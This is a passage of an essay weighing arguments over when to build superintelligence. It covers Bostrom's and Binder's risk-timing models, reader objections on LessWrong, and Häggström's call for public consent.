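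The third row shows that even someone who counts every future life shouldn't necessarily wait for perfect safety, since something else may destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks, so better safety techniques might simply encourage them to launch sooner. If nothing else threatens humanity, though, someone who counts every future life should keep waiting as long as the risk keeps falling noticeably.

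Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, though according to Bostrom they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Most people alive today would be dead by then. Someone who cares only about people alive today could still support the treaty if disaster is nearly certain and safety work is making little progress, if the promised 1,400 years of life are unrealistic, or if they care less about years that are centuries away. In Bostrom's model, if the risk is 50% and safety work makes no progress, the best choice is to launch immediately, but if people also discount future years by 3% a year, it is never to launch. With a lower risk and steady progress on safety, the case for waiting many decades depends heavily on counting people who don't exist yet.

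Bostrom draws a milder conclusion from his more complicated models. He suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. His reason is that researchers can learn the most about safety when they have the real system to study. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military projects.

Some LessWrong readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought Bostrom should never have started by considering only living people. One said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on an extremely tenuous chance of immortality. This isn't quite right, because a tenuous chance fails Bostrom's test. Someone with 40 years left who gambled them on a 1% chance of 1,400 more would give up 40 years for an average of 14. A better objection is that death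 isn't the worst possible outcome. If a few powerful people control the AI and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, some living people would be worse off than if they had died, and the 97% limit is much too high.

Another reader asked why Bostrom hadn't seriously compared superintelligence with other ways of curing aging. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or in freezing people for later revival would make it better for living people to wait longer for superintelligence. He added that he doesn't endorse the view that only existing people matter. He regards it as one part of a more plausible morality and thinks it's worth finding out what that part implies.

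Häggström finds this evasive, since politicians may quote the conclusion without the qualification. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and he thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. He has no survey to support his doubt, but the case for requiring consent doesn't depend on it, because people can refuse a risk even when taking it would raise their life expectancy, as a patient can refuse an operation.

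Living people may also care about what happens after they die. In the LessWrong discussion, one side cited nuclear waste policies that cover hundreds of years as evidence that they do. The other side cited falling birth rates and the finding by Schubert and colleagues that people don't generally see extinction as uniquely bad. If most people do want humanity to continue, a government that considers only their wishes has a reason to accept a longer delay. But the strength of that reason depends on how many people want this and how strongly, so 10^52 future lives would count for no more than 10^16 unless living people cared about the difference.
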